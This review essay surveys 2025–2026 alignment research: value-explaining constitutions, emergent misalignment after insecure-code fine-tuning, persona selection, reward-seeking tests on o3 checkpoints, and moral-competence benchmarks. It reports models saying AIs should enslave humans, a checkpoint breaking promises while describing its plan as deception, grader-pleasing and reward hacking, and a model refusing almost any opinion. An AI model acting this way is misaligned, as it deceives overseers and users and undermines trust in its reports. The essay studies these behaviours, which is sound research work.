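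With 175 billion parameters, the general preference model was almost as good as the specific one at penalizing the unwanted traits. It was also better at recognizing ordinary harmful responses than a preference model trained on human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness. But the general principles were effective only at that size, and versions with 52 billion parameters or fewer did much worse. The principles also worked less well for traits whose connection with humanity's good was unclear. For example, when the trait was an AI's insistence on its own identity, the preference model favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time.

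The principles were less general than the phrase "best for humanity" suggests. Several of the nine versions were about whether the AI put humanity ahead of its own interests, which comes close to naming the traits in the test.

Kundu and colleagues then used the general preference model, together with human feedback on helpfulness, to reward a chat model. The resulting model was nearly as harmless as one trained with the usual, longer constitution. However, when asked whether it would say things like "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", it answered "No" to almost everything and explained that an AI should not take sides. It may have learned the surface rule "express no preferences". A model that follows this rule can score well on questions about wanting power without judging what is good for people.

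Kundu and colleagues showed that a capable model can use a vague principle to sort responses. They did not test whether explaining a principle helps a model learn it, because the chat model never saw the principles during this training. The principles affected only which responses received high scores. The 2026 study, by contrast, put explanations into the text the model learned to predict.

They also describe a potentially huge problem with general principles. The AI has to decide what "good for humanity" means, and its interpretation will depend on its pretraining text, which comes from particular cultures, languages and periods. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with legal interpretation, adds that developers may struggle to detect this bias before releasing the model. Kundu and colleagues found that detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms,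 and concluded that both kinds of principle are useful.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI has also moved towards explaining the values behind its rules. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Models should serve what people actually intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

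The company does not want this judgment to replace people's own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the revision, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models should not pursue it on their own initiative. This is almost the opposite of the general principle that Kundu and colleagues tested. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against following instructions only literally, but also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user still decides whether to send it.

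Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same response. Such examples do not show a model what to do in difficult cases. They have the same weakness as the five honesty verdicts, which fitted both the rule and the principle. An example in which faithfulness to the user's intent and harm minimization supported different responses would teach more about how OpenAI wants models to weigh the two values.

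There is no public evidence yet about how well OpenAI's models learn these values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new training methods and plans to share results later. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The company could repeat Anthropic's comparison by training some copies of a model on the Spec's examples alone and others on the same examples with explanations, then testing both on cases where the values conflict.

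## When narrow training spreads to unrelated behaviour

Training a Claude model on advice about power grids and copyright made it less likely to blackmail anyone, but bad conduct can also spread from narrow training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant writes code with a security flaw without mentioning it. On subjects unrelated to programming, the trained model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

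The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for the flaws, for example to teach a computer security class. This model gave almost no harmful answers to the other questions.

So practice in writing insecure code is not enough to cause the effect. The rewritten requests changed the motive that the code suggested. Suppose that after pretraining, a model puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 that the assistant in a conversation means well. Suppose also that when asked for ordinary help, a well-meaning programmer leaves a hidden flaw 5% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each flawed example favours malice by 10 to 1, so six examples turn the odds from 1,000 to 1 against malice to 1,000 to 1 in its favour. But if a teacher asks for flawed code, both kinds of programmer supply it, and even 6,000 such examples leave the odds unchanged.

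An incompetent programmer would leave flaws in code, as would a malicious one. The hostile answers suggest that the model learned malice rather than incompetence, though the experiment does not show why.

The control result has another possible explanation. A model already gives flawed code a high probability after a request for it, so the loss on those examples starts low and training changes the weights less. A smaller change might affect unrelated behaviour less, whatever motive the code suggests. Researchers could check this by training both models until their weights had changed by the same amount.

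Evidence from inside a network favours the motive explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a pattern of activity that grew stronger in models with emergent misalignment. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening it produced harmful answers, and weakening it reduced them.

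### The persona selection hypothesis

Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out a general version of this idea in *The persona selection model* (2026). It is the hypothesis that Del Pinal and colleagues set out to test, on which later training mostly selects and refines one of the characters a model learned to simulate in pretraining. A simple way to write this is

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(c) × P(answer | prompt, c)

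where c is a character and P(c) is the weight the model gives it. Training that only taught a coding habit would change the last term, and only for prompts about code. Training that changes P(c) affects answers on every subject. The character works like an overhypothesis, since evidence about one kind of behaviour changes what to expect of all the others. This would also help explain why stories about well-behaved AIs improved models' conduct.

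Many generalizations fit the same examples, as with Goodman's emeralds, so a model may infer a character its developer did not intend.

### Four constitutions

If the hypothesis is right, good conduct should also spread from narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues call this emergent alignment. They first trained their small base model, Mistral-7B, only to be helpful. It then gave harmful answers to 92% of the requests in a safety test. They wrote four constitutions:

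- a consequentialist one, on which the right action is the one with the best outcome
- a deontological one, which forbids acts such as coercion whatever good they might do
- a virtue-based one, which asks the AI to be truthful and just and to use its own judgment
- a subordinate one, adapted from Aristotle's account of natural slaves, which asks the AI to pursue goals that humans set and not to question ultimate ends

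For each constitution, the researchers trained three copies of the helpful model, each on 500 helpful exchanges and 500 harmful requests with revised answers. The harmful requests were of many kinds for one copy, only harassment for another, and only illegal activity for the third.

The researchers withheld one category of harm from each narrow set. Two AI judges screened 700 harassment requests for anything involving chemical or biological material and removed two. They also screened 700 illegal requests for misinformation and found none. Each model then answered 240 test requests five times. The table shows the percentage of answers that Claude Sonnet 4 judged harmful.

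| Constitution | All requests, broad training | All requests, harassment training | All requests, illegality training | Chemical and biological requests, harassment training | Misinformation requests, illegality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue-based | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
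| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |
| None (helpful-only model) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |

The last two columns show the withheld categories. Harm rates there fell by 53 to 77 percentage points, so safe behaviour spread beyond the kind of request in the training data, but it spread unevenly. Models trained on harassment still helped with a third to almost half of the chemical and biological requests, compared with 8% to 14% for the broadly trained models.

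Models trained on illegal requests also did about as well as the broadly trained ones on chemical and biological requests, with harm rates of 5% to 14%. Some of this may be due to overlap between the two categories, because requests about drugs or weapons can belong to both, and the researchers had screened the illegal requests only for misinformation. These models' low overall harm rates are therefore weaker evidence of spreading than the results for misinformation.

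Del Pinal and colleagues emphasize that the constitution that worked best near the training data did not always work best far from it. The virtue-based model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after harassment training, at 18.5% against 22.0%. After broad training, the consequentialist, deontological and virtue-based models handled misinformation about equally well, but after illegality training the consequentialist model did clearly worse than the other two. They conclude that developers should measure how well an ethical outlook generalizes to unfamiliar requests, as well as how safe it makes a model on familiar ones.

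The advice is sensible, but these rankings are weak evidence for it. The significance tests treated five answers to the same request as five independent results, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Each combination of constitution and training set also had only one model, so a second training run might have changed the order. The consequentialist constitution projected best from harassment but third best from illegality, which suggests that projectability depends on the combination of outlook and examples. The subordinate constitution's last place is more reliable, since that constitution had the highest overall harm rate after all three kinds of training.

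### A general habit of refusing

All four constitutions recommend turning down these requests, so the safety test cannot show why a model refused. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. The 500 helpful examples make blanket refusal unlikely, but the rule "decline anything that sounds harmful" fits the training data as well as any of the constitutions, and it would also lead the model to refuse requests about weapons and misinformation. To detect this surface rule, the test would need harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A comparison model trained on the same refusals without the moral reasons would also help.

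One result suggests that the models learned more from the answers than a habit of refusing. The constitution that most favours obedience produced the most compliance with harmful requests, even though its sample training answer refused the harmful request, as the others did.

The researchers also used a questionnaire to test whether each model had acquired a specific outlook or just a general tendency to be good. They asked the model whether it would say each of 360 statements, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". About half the statements for each outlook contradicted it, so a model could not score well by always saying yes. The judge also considered the model's reasons, so when a consequentialist model endorsed improving one's character because this leads to good outcomes, the judge did not count that as agreement with virtue ethics.

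| Model | Agreement with utilitarianism | Agreement with deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, broad training | 82% | 13% |
| Consequentialist, harassment training | 84% | 32% |
| Consequentialist, illegality training | 75% | 56% |
| Deontological, broad training | 16% | 63% |
| Deontological, harassment training | 35% | 96% |
| Deontological, illegality training | 60% | 94% |

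To compare the constitutions, Del Pinal and colleagues subtracted a model's average shift on the other three outlooks from its shift towards its own:

V = Δ_own − (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + Δ_3) / 3

Harassment training moved the deontological model 33 points towards deontology and an average of 11 points away from the other outlooks, so V was 44. Across the three kinds of training, V was 23 to 49 for the consequentialist models and 20 to 44 for the deontological ones. It was −3 to 9 for the virtue-based models, partly because the helpful-only model already agreed with virtue ethics 93% of the time. For the subordinate models, V was −1 to 17. After broad training, the subordinate model agreed with 33% of the statements about deferring to authority, down from 57%, mainly because it hedged.

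A habit of refusing cannot produce the opposite shifts in the table. But agreeing with a theory is weak evidence that the theory guides a model's conduct, and these models had practised stating it. The deontological training answer to a question about ruining a co-worker's reputation ends with the statement that rightness depends on moral norms, not on good outcomes. A model trained on hundreds of such answers has had plenty of practice for a questionnaire about whether it would follow moral rules whatever the consequences, because the doctrine is almost the same even though the topic is new.

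The persona hypothesis also does not predict that narrow training would make the deontological model agree with deontology far more often than broad training did. After broad training, the model agreed with deontology no more often than the helpful-only model did.

The experiment would be more informative if the models had to act in cases where their theories disagree. A user might ask for help breaking a promise to one colleague to spare several others a loss. A consequentialist model should be more likely to help than a deontological one, even if neither was trained on questions about promises.

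Reward-based training can also spread good conduct. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI rewarded truthfulness, acceptance of correction and similar traits in realistic scenarios, and found improvements on several broader tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the core results on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, including better behaviour in subject areas left out of training and more resistance to prompts that push a model into a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker on two other open models. They suspect that their data was not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. A developer therefore cannot assume that training which spreads well in one model will do so in another.

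### Pleasing the grader

In reward-based training, a model can also learn to do whatever is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores its answers. When the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended, a model that aims for high scores earns the same scores as one that shares the developers' intention, so no amount of such training favours one over the other.

Researchers call the first kind of model a reward-seeker. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score through unintended actions. A famous game-playing program that spun its boat in circles was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeker may behave as intended for the wrong reason, such as declining to cheat on a coding test because it expects the grader to notice.

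Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt does not work well, because a model may recognize a test and choose the answer it thinks an evaluator wants. They therefore used synthetic document training to change what the model believes:

1. Train one copy of a model on thousands of documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite.
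2. Train a second copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, and compare how often they show the behaviour.

If R is the rate of behaviour f, G is the grader and D is the other authority, the measure is

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

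Early experiments showed that the two authorities' preferences had to conflict. In these experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. A model whose goal is to serve users could similarly adopt the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. It has no reason to do so if the documents describe users as wanting the opposite.

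The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please either users, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version sided slightly with the grader, so a small gap in the grader's favour is not strong evidence of reward-seeking. The researchers attribute this result to the version's training, which had to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

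They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The first preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against EU law. This suggests that the later checkpoints had not simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened the gaps in those conflicts too.

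The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can finish the work only by breaking the promise.

| Beliefs from the documents | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

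Swapping the preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. An authority wanted honesty in both rows, but the late checkpoint usually kept its promise only when that authority was the grader. In one transcript, the model recalls the leadership's view, reasons that the grader only runs tests, describes its own plan as deception, and carries it out. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify a report, gave similar results.

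This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. It is less clear how widely the finding applies. The documents described situations much like the promise task, and the released o3 also had safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji reports a replication attempt that did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. Reward-seeking may need more or different reinforcement learning than Olmo received.

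Training that explicitly taught models to cheat also affected some models more than others. For a preference about how to write loops, it raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

### How rewards spread traits they do not mention

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common without rewarding it, if the trait tends to occur in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that one can judge from the answer alone, it is

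ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make it more inclined to agree with users. For example, a model might follow a user's hint in half its answers, and be right 90% of the time when it follows the hint and 60% of the time when it does not. If a training step makes each right answer 1.1 times as likely, and wrong ones correspondingly less likely, the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 53%. If the model were right only 30% of the time when it followed the hint, the same reward would lower that share to 48.6%.

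Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with hints of varying accuracy, rewarding only correct answers. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong hints swayed the model. But each estimate uses the answers' probabilities after the training step, so it explains a change afterwards rather than forecasting it.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They hope these measurements will help test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The variety of the training tasks may be one of these pressures. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

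Training on varied tasks can favour grader-pleasing over habits suited to a single type of task. Suppose each of 100 training steps makes any strategy that earned the reward 1.1 times as common. If all 100 steps use one type of task, a habit suited to that task grows as fast as grader-pleasing. If they are spread evenly over ten types, each habit grows in only ten steps, while grader-pleasing grows in all 100. Grader-pleasing then gains on each habit by a factor of 1.1^90, or about 5,300, which is enough to overtake a habit that started out 1,000 times as common.

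Doing what users want also works across all ten types of task, so variety can strengthen the intended principle in the same way. This fits Anthropic's finding that more varied training improved behaviour in the honeypots. Variety favours neither strategy unless the grader makes mistakes. If the grader wrongly rewards a bad answer in ten of the 100 steps, serving the user earns the reward only 90 times, and grader-pleasing gains on it by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

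## Testing whether moral judgments follow the relevant reasons

O3's late checkpoint would have seemed honest to anyone who saw only the runs where it believed the grader wanted honesty. In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues argued that most research on AI morality has the same limitation. They distinguish moral competence, which requires responding to the morally relevant considerations, from "moral performance", which requires only morally appropriate outputs. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, the team holds that current tests can show performance but not competence. They think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for example when it helps allocate organs for transplant.

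The main worry is that models may be imitating human judgments. They have probably read most of the moral test questions that psychologists and philosophers have written, along with people's discussions of the answers. A model may condemn pushing a man in front of a trolley because it remembers that most people do. It could also have learned to reproduce the explanations people give, which is the "moral ventriloquism" hypothesis.

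Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases designed to mislead a model that relies on resemblance. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one of their examples, in which a man donates sperm to his son. The child and the man who raises it would be half-siblings, so the case looks like incest, but no relatives have sex with each other. A model that matches words to verdicts may condemn it as incest. A model that considers why incest is wrong would find that most of the reasons don't apply, and might instead raise the question of what the family plans to tell the child. Such a case stops being useful once later models are trained on descriptions of it, as may have happened with Anthropic's blackmail test.

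May told UAB Reporter that he does not believe current AI systems have moral competence, though future ones might. The lack of good tests supports the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown whether current systems have it.

### Two rates

A tester can find out which considerations a verdict depends on by changing one feature of a case at a time. Haas and colleagues propose varying a range of features in each test question, some morally relevant and some not. If the question is about lying to one's spouse, for example, a planned surprise party is relevant but the day of the week is not.

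This gives two rates:

invariance rate, I = irrelevant changes after which the verdict stays / all irrelevant changes

sensitivity rate, S = relevant changes after which the verdict moves as it should / all relevant changes

Suppose a tester writes 100 cases like the one in which a seller says a crashed car has never been in an accident, and alters each in three ways. The first version moves the sale to another day. In the second, the seller hides the crash with a true remark, such as that the car passed its last inspection. In the third, the seller and buyer are actors performing a play. The table shows how many of the 100 verdicts would be right after each change.

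| Model | Another day (verdict should stay) | Misleading truth (verdict should stay) | Stage play (verdict should move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "wrong" | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Follows "never state a falsehood" | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows "do not mislead people who rely on you" | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The model that always answers "wrong" has a perfect invariance rate, because nothing can change its mind. Its sensitivity rate is 0. To combine the two rates, one can calculate how much more often a verdict moves when it should than when it should not:

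D = S − (1 − I)

D is 0 for the constant model and for the coin, 100 percentage points for the model that follows the principle, and −50 points for the model that follows the falsehood rule. A more realistic model might keep 184 of the 200 verdicts that should stay the same and change 70 of the 100 that should change, giving an invariance rate of 92%, a sensitivity rate of 70%, and a D of 62 points.

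The falsehood rule would also have had a perfect invariance rate if the tester had changed only the day. To distinguish a surface rule from a principle, the tester must change the surface feature while keeping the reason in some cases, and do the reverse in others.

### Real dilemmas retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest of the recent invariance studies. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways that were meant to preserve the conflict, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten posts agreed that all of them did. Four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

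| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or a sentence added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |

Some of these changes are due to chance. Across three runs on the same unaltered post, the models gave different verdicts in 8.3% of cases on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of trivial edits falls largely within this noise. But this comparison overstates the noise, because three verdicts have more opportunities to disagree than one new verdict compared with the usual one. The matching noise figure is probably between 3% and 6%. For GPT-4.1, trivial edits changed 7.3% of verdicts, well above the higher estimate of its noise, 3.9%, so they seem to have had a small effect beyond chance.

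Retelling the story had a much larger effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to narrative perspective, but the original posts were already in the first person. The first-person retelling, which mainly removed the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?", still changed 21.3% of verdicts. Switching to the third person added only 6 percentage points. Much of the effect may therefore come from the forum's language, which could prompt a model to predict how the forum would vote. More than half of the models' original verdicts blamed the other party.

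The persuasive remarks are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea even though caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models switched to blaming him. Across all the posts, this kind of remark raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and saying that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3. Other people's disapproval is some evidence about what happened, so a change of verdict could be reasonable in that case, but a confident tone is much weaker evidence.

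Models also changed their verdicts when only the instructions changed. On 100 unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models were asked to explain their verdict before giving it, and 22.5% changed when the instructions were moved into the system prompt. Without any instructions, the models gave free-form advice, and the verdict that another model inferred from this advice differed from the original in 55% of cases. An earlier study, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could by itself change a model's answers.

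Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the question matters more than anything in the story. Their figures do not quite support this. For the format tests, they chose posts so that each of the four verdicts was equally common, which left out many of the cases where the other party was clearly to blame and verdicts changed least. The 55% figure also includes some misreadings, since two people who sorted 100 pieces of advice using the same categories agreed only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on the simpler question of whether the advice blamed the narrator.

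Four models that reason before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. In the reasoning the researchers could read, models that rechecked their conclusions tended to be less consistent, probably because they rechecked mostly in hard cases.

### Bad smells and pleasant picnics

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) borrows its method from studies in which smells and background noise appeared to affect how willing people were to help. The researchers collected 30 short narratives and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. A narrative might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers placed each narrative or image before a moral question and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

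In dilemmas without a clear answer, the narratives changed these probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The changes were larger in some clear cases. After an unpleasant narrative, the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, fell by 30 points on average. But unpleasant narratives lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so simply having extra text before the question caused much of the drop. The emotional content mattered more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday conduct. Unpleasant narratives raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no narrative, and by 53 compared with a neutral one.

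Irrelevant context may affect a model's moral judgments because the model confuses what someone should do with what they are likely to do. For example, Qwen3-4B's reasoning included how an unpleasant experience with a roommate might influence what the user would do next. That experience is relevant to predicting someone's behaviour but not to judging what they should do. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

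These effects are large, but most of the models were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 was the only large one, and its answers changed less. A change in probability also doesn't always change the verdict. If the probability of the right action falls from 95% to 75%, the model will still usually choose it, whereas a fall from 55% to 45% changes its most likely answer. This is one reason verdicts change most often in ambiguous cases.

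### The same considerations in a noisy prompt

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested much larger models with Shaw and colleagues' narratives and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 machine-written cases that combine moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, in four areas of social life. The researchers added one of the narratives, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history to the cases. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions.

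A separate program converted each feature into numbers representing its meaning. The researchers matched every feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other, and averaged the similarities. A score of 1 means the two lists have the same content. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much weaker model with half a billion parameters scored close to that range in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

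The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers argue that the moral content stayed much the same. Average similarity can stay high even when a model omits an important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case. When an irrelevant story is added in front, its new list matches nine of them with similarities of 0.88 but omits the one that should decide the case, whose closest match scores only 0.61. The average is (9 × 0.88 + 0.61) / 10, or about 0.85, which is near the top of the models' range. It would help to know how similar a model's lists are when it is given the same clean case twice, and how much they change when one decisive fact changes.

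The optimistic result is compatible with Shaw and colleagues' findings because it came from larger, newer models that had to list considerations rather than choose an action. A model could name the same considerations in both versions and still weigh them differently after reading about a foul smell. Giving the eight large models Shaw and colleagues' original questions would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the task.

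Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. A model that listed "honesty, harm, fairness, consent" for every case would score perfectly on invariance, much like a model that always answers "wrong".

### Finding what matters

In earlier experiments, first released in 2025, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) asked six models and some members of the public to identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a judgment and say what else they would need to know. Almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

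The first experiment used 12 published cases, and no model did reliably worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks. The second used 12 unpublished cases, with less morally loaded language and the relevant features mixed in with irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did reliably worse at identifying what mattered. The researchers estimated a score β for each model, with the human answers at 0, so the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

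P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's probability of being preferred fell from 53% to 41% (β fell from 0.14 to −0.35), and DeepSeek V3's fell from 54% to 47%. GPT-4o had been preferred 58% of the time, but in the second experiment it was no longer reliably different from people.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary test cases make models look better than they are, because the writer has already picked out what matters. That is plausible, but the cases with irrelevant details were also new. Models may have done well on the published cases because those were in their training data, and the experiment cannot separate this advantage from the effect of the irrelevant details. Testing models on the same new cases with and without those details could isolate their effect.

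The human standard is also unusual because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, perhaps because ordinary people are good at this task or because the judges did not recognize what philosophers do well.

A model could pass one of this experiment and MORPH-1K and fail the other, so their results are compatible. *Discerning What Matters* compared a model's answers with people's, while MORPH-1K compared a model's answers on the clean version with its answers on the noisy one. A model that overlooked the same consideration in both versions would look stable in MORPH-1K, although people would have done better.

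### The dispute over philosophers' rubrics

One can also ask experts what a good answer should contain, instead of comparing answers. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 if a good answer should meet it, or from −1 to −3 if a good answer should avoid it. The score is meant to run from 0 to 100. For example, if a dilemma's criteria had weights of 3, 2 and −3, an answer that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 6 of 8 points, or a score of 75.

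The researchers scored the reasoning of 14 models. On average, it satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about weighing them logically. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention that students who rely on the tutor too much might do worse in their next tournament. The scores were almost uncorrelated with the models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

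In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar replied that the comparison was unfair. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer might contain, while the models had to write an answer, and even a good answer leaves some points out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write the same kind of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and checked how many of the philosophers' points the models' criteria included.

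| Model | Score for its answers | Score for its own list of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

This is good evidence that the low scores did not come from ignorance of the relevant considerations. But the small models' results cast doubt on whether the new task measures much skill. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long list of common moral concerns will include many of the philosophers' points, and irrelevant points do not lower the score. As a control, researchers could score each list against the philosophers' criteria for a different dilemma. If the lists still scored 60 or 70, much of the success would come from points that fit almost any case.

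Zhu and Lazar also criticized the philosophers' criteria. The instructions for *MoReBench* required each criterion to describe what most good answers would include, without depending on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as failing this requirement and rewrote those, with another model checking its work. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow because they required a particular phrasing or combined several points. But models score almost the same on the rewritten criteria. Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either a 4-billion-parameter model reasons about morality almost as well as one of the best models of early 2026, or the new criteria are too easy to satisfy.

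Neither side has a full comparison with human answers. In the closest check, experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas. Even their high-quality analyses averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a score below 1 does not show that a model reasons worse than an expert. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons. Listing a consideration shows that a model can recognize it, but to show that the model's verdict depends on it, a sensitivity test would have to find that removing the consideration changes the verdict.

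### When reasonable people disagree

Most tests still assume that each case has a correct verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. They found that 75% compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' answers, while only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. They object that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer.

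If 60% of thoughtful people condemn an act and 40% accept it, scoring models against the majority view treats the minority's answer as a mistake. Accepting both answers avoids this, but then a model can pass by always giving the same one. *MoReBench* instead scores the reasoning and leaves the conclusion open. When experts argued for opposite conclusions in a check with 30 dilemmas, their scores did not reliably differ. A companion set of 150 cases states the standard in advance by asking models to reason within a named moral theory. Models did better with Kant's ethics and utilitarianism than with virtue ethics or a theory based on bargaining between self-interested people. These cases test whether a model can apply a theory, but not whether it would use that theory without being asked.

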